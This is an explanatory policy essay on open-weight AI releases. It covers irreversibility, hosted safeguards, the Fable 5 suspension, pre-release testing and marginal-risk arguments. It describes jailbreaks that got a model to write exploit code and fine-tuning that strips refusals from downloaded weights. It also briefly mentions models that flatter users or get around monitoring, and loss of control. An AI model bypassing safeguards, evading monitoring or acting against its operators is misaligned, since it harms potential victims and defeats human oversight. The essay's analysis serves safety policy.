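# Open model weights, published techniques and the case for stricter testing before release

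## What can be withdrawn after release and what cannot

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Training sets these numbers, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models. People often call them "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

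Publishing a model's weights has advantages. A clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a university that could never afford to train a large model can study one. Users also gain a model that no company can later change or discontinue. This permanence is also the source of the safety worry, because nobody can withdraw the model from a criminal either. A dangerous technique also cannot be withdrawn once others have read about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes the release of weights as irreversible. It treats as unsettled whether some open-weight models should face more rigorous testing before release or be exempt from rules that bind other developers.

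### Where the safeguards sit

Most people use models through hosted access. They type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another). The weights stay on the developer's servers, which return the answers.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, which costs far less than training it from scratch. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Developers use much the same process for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working ransomware. The learned refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too, and can often remove them with further training.

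System safeguards are the programs and procedures that the developer runs around the model, outside its weights. They include logs that staff search for signs of abuse, rules for closing accounts, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If a user phrases a request for ransomware cleverly enough to get past the model's refusal training, a classifier may still stop it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the classifier, unless they choose to install one.

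### One misuse, two models

Suppose that a criminal group uses a model to search hospital software for flaws and to write code that exploits them.

If the model is hosted, the developer has a record of the group's requests, and an automated alert or a member of staff can detect the pattern. However, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a study of how developers can respond to incidents after launch, warn that monitoring teams may face more data than they can handle and that skilled attackers may evade them. If an alert does fire, the developer can close the group's accounts within minutes, although the group can try to return under another name. If the group reached the model through another company's app, the developer will find it harder to identify them.

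Staff then update the filter by training its classifier on the prompts that got through. Once they install the new version on the servers, it applies to every user from the next request onward, and no user has to agree to or download anything.

A repair can take time, and the developer can restrict the service in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues list several options: capping prompts per hour, reducing how much text the model can process at once, removing web browsing and other tools, disabling fine-tuning, or limiting access to approved customers. In one of their hypothetical incidents, users create agents from a company's model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the cap only after spending several months identifying the culprits.

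The last resort is to withdraw the model altogether. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it produced false statements. Both were so new that few businesses depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once hospitals or power firms have built a model into their work, because shutting it down would then also cause harm.

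A complete shutdown of a hosted model ends further use but cannot undo past use. The exploit code the group has already received stays on its computers.

If the same group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees none of the requests, so it learns of the misuse from victims, the police or the press, if it learns at all. The group has no account to close, and an improved classifier has no effect on people who do not run one. The developer also cannot slow the model down, remove its tools or switch it off. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for the same reason, calling its restrictions "largely unenforceable"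 for such models.

After release, the developer can still publish a corrected version, and careful businesses will probably adopt it. This matters more for accidents than for crime, because the criminal group has no reason to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms building on an open model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot make them take the fix.

The developer can also ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers commonly publish models and code, to delete the files. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers. It does much less to stop people who are determined to get the files. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a toxicity test the company required. 404 Media reported that several people had already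 downloaded it and that they uploaded it again to both Hugging Face and GitHub. The case is evidence only of how fast copies spread, because nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

Takedowns can also fail after a warning. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models that recreate real people's likenesses. Its users organised an archiving effort, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face links to the models they had found for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and the company removed some and left others up.

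The remaining control is the licence, which sets the terms under which people may use the file. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users used it anyway, and concludes that developers often have little power to enforce such terms. A licence probably restrains a company that can be found and has a reputation to protect, but it will not restrain the group in the example.

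Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company can monitor, filter and ban like any other host, but the people it bans can move to another host or run the model themselves.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A large-scale recall took place in June 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had more safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

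On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

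The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same and that so narrow a finding did not justify a recall. Because this is the company's account of its own dispute with the government, its view of how serious the bypass was deserves some caution. The administration's stated reason is consistent with Anthropic's account of the cause. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

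Anthropic took much the same steps as the developer in the hosted example. It trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report, which by its own measure blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

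Anthropic says the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the suspension cut off Americans along with everyone else because the company could not tell them apart. There is no evidence that the suspension prevented an attack, and Anthropic said it had heard of no jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The episode did show that a single order to one company could stop further use of a model everywhere, and that the company could restore the model once it had changed the safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the same order could have stopped it from distributing the file, but would not have affected the copies people had made in the three days before the order.

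### Degrees of openness

Developers have more than two ways to release a model, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table uses Bengio and colleagues' slightly finer scale and adds vetted download from Solaiman.

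| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still take back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | All further use | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into their own software | All further use, for one customer or for all | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
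| API with hosted fine-tuning | Also train a customised version that stays on the developer's servers | All further use, customised versions included | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Vetted download | Hold the file, if the developer approves them | Permission, but not the copies | Weights for approved researchers |
| Public weights | Download, run and alter the model | Nothing that others have copied | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
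| Fully open | Also study and reuse the training data and code | Nothing that others have copied | GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) |

Policy writers use "structured access" to mean hosted access on conditions the developer sets. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Shevlane and summarises it as access through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Vetted download also lets the developer choose who gets access, but the downloaded weights, like public ones, cannot be recalled. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague, though she grants that it still makes access harder.

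Developers can make a model more open at any time. In 2019 OpenAI used a staged release for its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, each larger than the last, and studying possible harms with outside partners along the way. It also added API access to its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after first offering the model through a hosted service.

A developer can withdraw access to a model only before the weights are released. It can close an API or stop offering fine-tuning, and restore either a month later. Once the weights are out, the most it can do is keep its next model closed. Developers also don't always choose when the weights come out. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, which was all the time the company had to learn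 from the hosted stage.

### Testing before release

Testing for dangerous capabilities aims to find out, before the public gets a model, whether it could help someone do serious harm. Testers give the model tasks that an attacker would want done and record how far it gets. AISI, for instance, sets models short cybersecurity problems at four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst with little security training could solve to those that need deep expertise. It also runs models through simulated computer networks. One of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

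Safeguard tests measure whether users can get at a capability that the developer has tried to block. Specialists called red-teamers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks. A developer can still release a very capable hosted model to the public if its safeguards hold up, which was Anthropic's reasoning for Fable 5.

Developers test their own models, private firms test under contract, and governments have set up their own testing bodies, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Anthropic reports that in the weeks before Fable 5 was released, its own teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Even so, by June 12 the US government had a report of a way to bypass them.

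O'Brien and colleagues expect late discoveries of this kind because testers cannot foresee every use, and because a model can become more capable after release as people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. People who download an open-weight model can also fine-tune it and strip out its protections, so Bengio and colleagues argue that developers who plan to publish weights should run the assessments that are standard for closed models and then test further to account for such changes.

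## The case for stricter testing before a release that cannot be undone

A developer that hosts its model can repair a gap in its testing after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes weights cannot, so AISI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and others conclude that it should test more strictly before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion in November 2026. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Companies that sell hosted models have a commercial reason to want open ones held to a higher standard, whereas Z.ai has the opposite interest, so its support counts for more.

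The argument they share runs as follows:

1. Some AI models can help people do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, or will soon be able to.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix.
3. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply, so the danger depends on what the model can do after they have altered it.
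4. If the developer overlooks a dangerous capability, anyone who wants to misuse it can therefore go on doing so until the rest of society has built defences.
5. Testing before release can find some of these capabilities while the developer can still act on the result.
6. The harder a mistake is to correct afterwards, the more effort it is worth spending to avoid it.

Developers should therefore test a model more strictly before publishing its weights than before offering it as a hosted service, and should withhold the weights if the results are bad enough.

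Nobody seriously disputes that publication is permanent, and both the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) and Tse and colleagues start from that point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company restored the previous version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

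There is also evidence that misuse persists. Citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These generators are far less capable than the models that raise concerns about biological weapons, but their use shows that criminals adopt and adapt open models.

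The claims about testing are less secure. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This does little to weaken the argument above, which requires only that tests catch some dangers. It is a bigger problem for the stronger rule that Özcan and colleagues reach, that a model which cannot be released safely "must not be released at all". If no test can show safety, a developer that took this literally could never publish a highly capable model. The rule is workable only if someone decides beforehand which test results count as safe enough, and Özcan and colleagues do want release decisions tied to concrete, testable criteria. Zhang notes that government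 bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference permanence makes. Suppose a company has trained a model with a 5% chance (p = 0.05) of having a dangerous capability nobody has noticed. If the model has the capability, people who exploit it cause 10 million dollars of damage a month (h = 10). If the company hosts the model, it finds and fixes the problem within one month (D = 1). If it has published the weights, the damage continues for two years (A = 24), until defences adapt, perhaps because software makers have repaired the flaws the model can find. The expected loss is the chance of the problem, times the monthly damage, times the number of months the damage lasts.

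Before release, the company can also run a test that has a 60% chance of finding the capability (s = 0.6). If the test finds the capability, the company removes it or cancels the release, and no damage occurs. The test costs $2 million in staff, computing and income lost to delay.

| Millions of dollars | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the test | 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 |
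| Loss that the test prevents | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 |
| Cost of the test | 2 | 2 |
| Net result of testing | −1.7 | +5.2 |

The model and the test are the same in both columns, but the test is worth its cost only if the company is going to publish the weights. The difference comes entirely from how long the harm lasts, and the test breaks even when the harm lasts a little under seven months.

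The result for open weights holds even if the numbers change fairly substantially. The test would still be worth running if it found only one dangerous capability in five, or if the chance that the model had one were 1.5% instead of 5%. For the hosted model, the test would be worth running only if that chance were above 33%.

Other assumptions in the example matter more, and people disagree about several of them. One is that nobody else would have released the same capability. If another company would have published an equally capable model six months later anyway, this release accounts for only six months of the damage. The test then prevents a loss of 1.8 million, which is less than the test costs.

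It also assumes that the hosted model stays on its developer's servers. If someone steals the weights, the damage lasts as long as it would after publication. If the chance of theft is above about one in four, testing is worthwhile for the hosted model too.

The monthly damage is the same in both columns, which is unrealistic. Filters and account bans should keep it lower for the hosted model from the first day. But hospitals and software firms can use open weights to find flaws in their own systems, and if they do so faster than attackers, the damage from an open model will be smaller or end sooner. The developer may also be able to shorten the period of damage a little, since AISI suggests that a safer replacement could make the harmful model obsolete earlier.

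The 60% chance of detection may be too high for open weights, because testers have to anticipate what other people will do to the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a small amount of further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can make it much more capable than its developer advertised. So a capability that nobody could draw out at release may appear a year later.

The example also assumes that damage builds up month by month. This fits fraud and hacking, where an attacker has to keep using the model, much better than it fits a pandemic. If a model gives one group working instructions for a virus in its first week, switching the model off in the fifth week does not take the instructions back. For harm of this kind, the difference between hosted and open models is much smaller, and the reason to test either is the size of the possible disaster.

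### What stricter testing involves

The simplest change is to lower the level of capability that causes concern. Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as having crossed such a threshold at a lower level than a hosted one, because access controls and other safeguards reduce a hosted model's risk. Suppose a model can break into a simulated corporate network without help. Its developer might reasonably host it, with classifiers that block hacking requests and staff who close the accounts of people who keep trying. Neither protection applies once people can run the weights themselves, so the developer might refuse to publish a model that could complete only half of the same attack.

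Developers should also test altered versions of a model. Ordinary tests question the model as its developer intends to ship it. Tse and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the worst the model could do. To get closer to the worst case, testers have to tamper with the model. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, they remove its refusals, train it on the dangerous task and measure how well it performs. Less obvious alterations include merging the model with another one, deleting some of its weights or storing the weights at lower precision. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

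Tse and colleagues want this work to start before training. They propose that developers estimate the "safety gap", the difference between what the model could do with its safeguards intact and with them removed. They cite research in which the gap widened as models grew larger, so the decision to train a larger model affects how much its safeguards will have to hold back. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model. A company that tested a model for its own website could not simply reuse the results if it later decided to publish the weights.

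Outside auditors need full access to do this properly, because an auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers cannot fine-tune the model or look at its internal workings. AISI's researchers' best guess is that full-access audits are one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

All of this takes time, and for open weights it has to be done before release. The developer of a hosted model keeps learning from logs and complaints for as long as the model runs, and can treat the first months of service as further testing. A longer test period would still leave gaps. Casper and colleagues warn that testing every possible alteration would take too much computing. Even ordinary fine-tuning has many settings, and nobody yet knows which combinations testers can safely skip.

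Staged release can gain some of that time. OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 in stages, and Bengio and colleagues recommend widening access to progressively larger groups so that developers can find flaws before everyone has the model. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options that stop short of full release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers, so the developer can stop the service by withholding its part. The constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another option is to release the weights in encrypted form, so that only the developer can prepare inputs for them. Current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

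Evidence from a hosted stage is limited because it shows only what people do while the host is watching and can close their accounts. Criminals may prefer to wait until they can download the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who offer hosted fine-tuning as a stage will usually not want to restrict what users train the model on, since the purpose is to observe realistic misuse. Users would then have less reason to disguise what they are doing.

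### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues turn these demands into a procedure for deciding whether to publish. It covers only models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match those of the most advanced models available. They want the heaviest testing, including a third-party audit, for an open release that would exceed the best closed models. They propose standard test protocols for a release that would equal those models and a simplified evaluation for one well below them. This keeps the burden off most people who publish models, such as a university group that releases a small translation system.

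One of the four dimensions the developer considers first is the deployment environment, the setting in which people will use the model, including its rules, users and any oversight. A company that offers a model through an API can enforce the same limits on every customer. Once the weights are published, the model may run in a hospital, a bank or a private home, and the developer will not know which.

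The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of people who might misuse a published model:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model with public tools on a single computing node;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build software agents around it;
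- well-resourced actors, with money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

Few people can retrain a very large model, but the groups on this list can help each other. A professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users can then download a version that refuses nothing. Because one capable group is enough, the developer cannot plan around the skill of the average user.

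The third dimension, enabling capability, is what the model makes possible without its safeguards. For a hosted model, the developer can assess the system as it will run, with refusals and monitoring in place. For open weights, it should assess the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. Tse and colleagues emphasize bottleneck abilities, those without which a harmful plan fails. If a group already has the materials for a weapon but can't solve one step in production, a model that solves that step matters more than one that is generally knowledgeable.

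The last dimension is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Secure software improves it, as do rules requiring companies to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Open weights can improve it too, by giving defenders a model they can adapt and run themselves. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, once defences are better.

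The developer makes one overall judgement across the four dimensions instead of scoring each one. This is flexible, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to check. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to the receiving society, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with no checks on DNA orders. The cautious reading is to judge a release by the least prepared places where someone could use it to start an attack that affects other countries.

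The judgement puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The zones come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, written largely for developers who keep control of their models. Each zone means something different once a model's weights are published.

| Zone | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer plans to publish weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | Launch with standard measures | Publish, provided that the risk is acceptable even for versions that others have stripped or retrained |
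| Yellow: tolerable | Launch with identity checks, filters and oversight of use | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while evaluating further |
| Red: unacceptable | Restrict deployment, and possibly development | Suspend or postpone release |

Opening the weights makes the most difference in the yellow zone, where a hosted model can go on sale to the public with extra protection. An open-weight model there mostly stays closed for the time being, since nearly all the options involve limiting who can get the weights. Z.ai took this route with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights later. If a developer puts an open-weight model in the green zone and discovers after release that it belongs in the red one, the developer has no remedy of its own, and Tse and colleagues can only recommend that hosting sites and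 others respond.

They also acknowledge that developers with different tolerance for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. With hosted models this disagreement does limited damage, because a careless company can still correct its mistake. With open weights, if four developers hold back a dangerous model and a fifth publishes its own version, the public has the capability anyway. The framework guides developers that want to be careful, but it gives little protection against those that do not.

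### Testing every capable model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed compulsory testing for closed as well as open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the leading American ones, and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter against restrictions. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors.

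Amodei replied on July 27 in a post published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban, and argued that one would target the wrong people because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber and biological risks and for alignment risks, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

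He agrees that open weights potentially pose a higher risk, but he thinks testing should establish whether a given open model is more dangerous, and that governments should not assume so in advance. Tse and colleagues do assume so, by lowering the threshold for any open-weight model near the frontier. The two approaches may give similar results. If testers examine each model in the form people will be able to use, they will test open models with their safeguards removed, and those models will fail more often.

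In the worked example, testing the hosted model lost money because the damage was modest. With the other numbers unchanged, testing it would pay once the monthly damage passed about 67 million dollars, and a serious biological or cyber attack could cost far more. Amodei worries particularly about biology. He thinks capable models may soon help people turn viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Switching off a hosted model would then come too late to help, as with the virus instructions in the worked example. His proposal for universal testing therefore rests on the size of the possible harm, and irreversibility is an extra reason to be careful with open weights.

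Anthropic sells hosted models, so the rule would burden some of its competitors, though it would burden Anthropic too. There is some evidence that Amodei did not invent the proposal in response to Kimi K3. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* shows him urging mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models in June, the month before Kimi K3. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. This doesn't show that he is right, but it weakens the charge of opportunism.

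The greater difficulty is enforcement. Amodei accepts in the July post that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China has its own reasons to fear them. American law could require tests of American models and perhaps of models sold in the United States, but it could not stop a company elsewhere from publishing an untested model that anyone could download.

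### Whether the argument covers loss of control

Most of the argument concerns people who misuse a model. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks that they say open release makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

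*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the two subjects separately, discussing open weights under misuse and connecting loss of control with developers who use AI systems to automate their own safety work and oversight. On this view, the danger of loss of control is mainly inside the leading companies. They have the most capable models, so they should encounter the problem first and have time to warn everyone else before open models catch up.

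The argument for including loss of control in the tests is that the usual precautions depend on an operator who is willing to log what the system does, limit its permissions and be ready to shut it down. A company with a reputation to lose will probably do at least some of this. Among the thousands of people who might run a capable open model, some will not bother, and a few may remove the limits deliberately. Companies would also have to recognise the warning signs and publish them, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

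In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei also listed serious alignment problems, alongside cyber and biological misuse, among the risks that open weights may increase. Bengio and colleagues write that the flaws firms inherit from an open model can include an ability to get around monitoring. Tse and colleagues name almost the same flaw in their section on accidents, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. They also adopt the earlier framework's red lines, including one for loss of control. A developer following their procedure would still check for it and would suspend publication if the model crossed that line. For now, though, they reject the claim that publication increases the danger of loss of control.

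Evidence on that claim will probably come slowly, because developers cannot see what happens to a downloaded model. If a system escaped its operator's control on a private server, the operator might not notice or might not want to report it. The lack of evidence is therefore a weaker reason to leave out loss of control than it would be for a hosted model, whose developer keeps records. But advocates of including it have yet to show a case in which an open-weight model got out of control because nobody took the precautions its developer would have taken.

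## The reply that only the added risk counts

The case for stricter testing charges a release with all the damage that people do with the published model. Many defenders of open weights object that some of this damage would have happened anyway, because the people responsible would have used another model, a search engine or a textbook. They want to count only the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds:

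marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it does not

In the worked example above, another company published an equally capable model six months later. Correcting for that lowered the loss that testing prevented from 7.2 million dollars to 1.8 million. Defenders of the marginal-risk position want to make the same correction for every release.

The strongest version of this position holds that withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would have misused it have no equally good alternative. If ten models of the same ability are already public, an eleventh developer that keeps its weights private protects nobody and deprives the clinic and the university that would have used them. Comparing open models with the alternatives also guards against unequal treatment. Nearly every useful tool helps some criminals, so a regulator who looks only at open models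 will always find harm, and may ban them while ignoring a hosted model that would have helped the same criminals just as much. A defender of this position can accept that open models do harm and still ask anyone who wants to restrict a release to show that the restriction would reduce that harm.

### Six steps for estimating the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this position into a procedure. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities, though a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. The procedure borrows from threat modelling, in which computer security specialists list who might attack a system and how. The paper applies the procedure to two kinds of misuse, automated searches for security flaws in software and fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

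1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who would do it and their resources. Flaw-hunters range from lone hackers to groups backed by states. The people who make the fake images are mostly individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures.
2. **Describe the risk that exists without open models.** Hackers have long used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software. One bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images of women using older techniques.
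3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws. A nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across online platforms.
4. **Look for evidence that open models add risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that hosting would help much, because honest programmers ask models to find flaws all the time and a host can't easily tell who is asking. The images were different. Users had fine-tuned open models to depict particular people, and anyone could then use the result without technical skill, whereas the developer of a hosted model can block such requests.
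5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Nobody can withdraw the image generators, many of which run on an ordinary laptop, but websites can remove versions that users have built specifically for sexual images.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis of software flaws assumes that defenders will go on having better tools than attackers, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between them.

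Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images, so the procedure does not favour publication automatically.

The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and the assumption in the last step now looks much less reliable. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes models itself, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic hosts that model rather than releasing its weights, so the report is not evidence of harm from open weights. But anyone relying on the 2024 result would have to redo the last three steps.

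### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how many of the six steps it covered. Six of the seven were incomplete, usually because they lacked a comparison.

Hazell's study of spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends emails tailored to the victim, clearly explained how unskilled people could leave the writing to a language model, but it barely covered whether the filters already built into email services would catch the messages. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but a propagandist also has to run fake accounts and stop platforms from banning them, and Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs more than the writing. Gopal and colleagues examined whether an open model could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus, but didn't compare it with what the same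 people could learn from the internet or from a jailbroken closed model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also left out this comparison when it discussed malware.

The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, examined AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They established the existing level of risk by finding that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of all child sexual abuse material on the forums they studied. They then showed that most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, and described how such images add to the work of moderators and police who are trying to find real children.

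As Kapoor and colleagues say, an incomplete study may still be correct. But by itself it doesn't show whether open models have raised the risk. Kapoor and colleagues also call the research insufficient to characterise the added risk for several kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues later wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

With so little evidence available, much depends on who has to supply it. Nearly every release will go ahead if critics must first prove harm, while many will have to wait if developers must prove that their models add little risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose that policymakers consider intervening once research has shown the added risk to be large enough. This is a sensible default for decisions that can be revised. It is much harder to defend for publishing weights, because publication can't be reversed and the research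 may come too late to prevent it.

### The choice of baseline

Even with perfect evidence, it would still be unclear what to compare a release with. Suppose a testing body gives untrained volunteers a new open model, with its refusals removed, and a task that stands in for one difficult step in making a weapon. In this invented example, 30% of them finish. The testers then give four other groups the same task with different tools.

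| What the other group uses | Share who finish | What the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 20 points |
| A hosted model with working safeguards | 12% | 18 points |
| The best existing open model, refusals removed | 28% | 2 points |
| A hosted model whose safeguards the group has bypassed | 35% | Nothing |

A campaigner could cite a trial to say that the new model triples the success rate, and its developer could cite the same trial to say that the model makes almost no difference.

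The definition of marginal risk settles part of the disagreement. "Without the release" means the world as it would otherwise be, which includes older open models, jailbroken hosted models and web search. Each attacker's gain should therefore be measured against the best tool that attacker could otherwise get. Someone able to bypass a hosted model's safeguards gains nothing from the new release, while someone who can only download a stripped model gains two points. If the new model were the first of its kind to have public weights and hosted safeguards worked, most attackers would gain 18 points. The comparison with web search is also useful, but it measures how much AI models as a whole have added.

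A hosted model whose safeguards have been bypassed is the least stable of these baselines. Kapoor and colleagues are right that nobody should assume hosted safeguards work, but a host can repair them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a developer publishes weights because a hosted rival is currently easy to jailbreak, the jailbreak may be fixed within a month, while the weights will remain available. Closed developers also make marginal-risk arguments. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 directive by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws.

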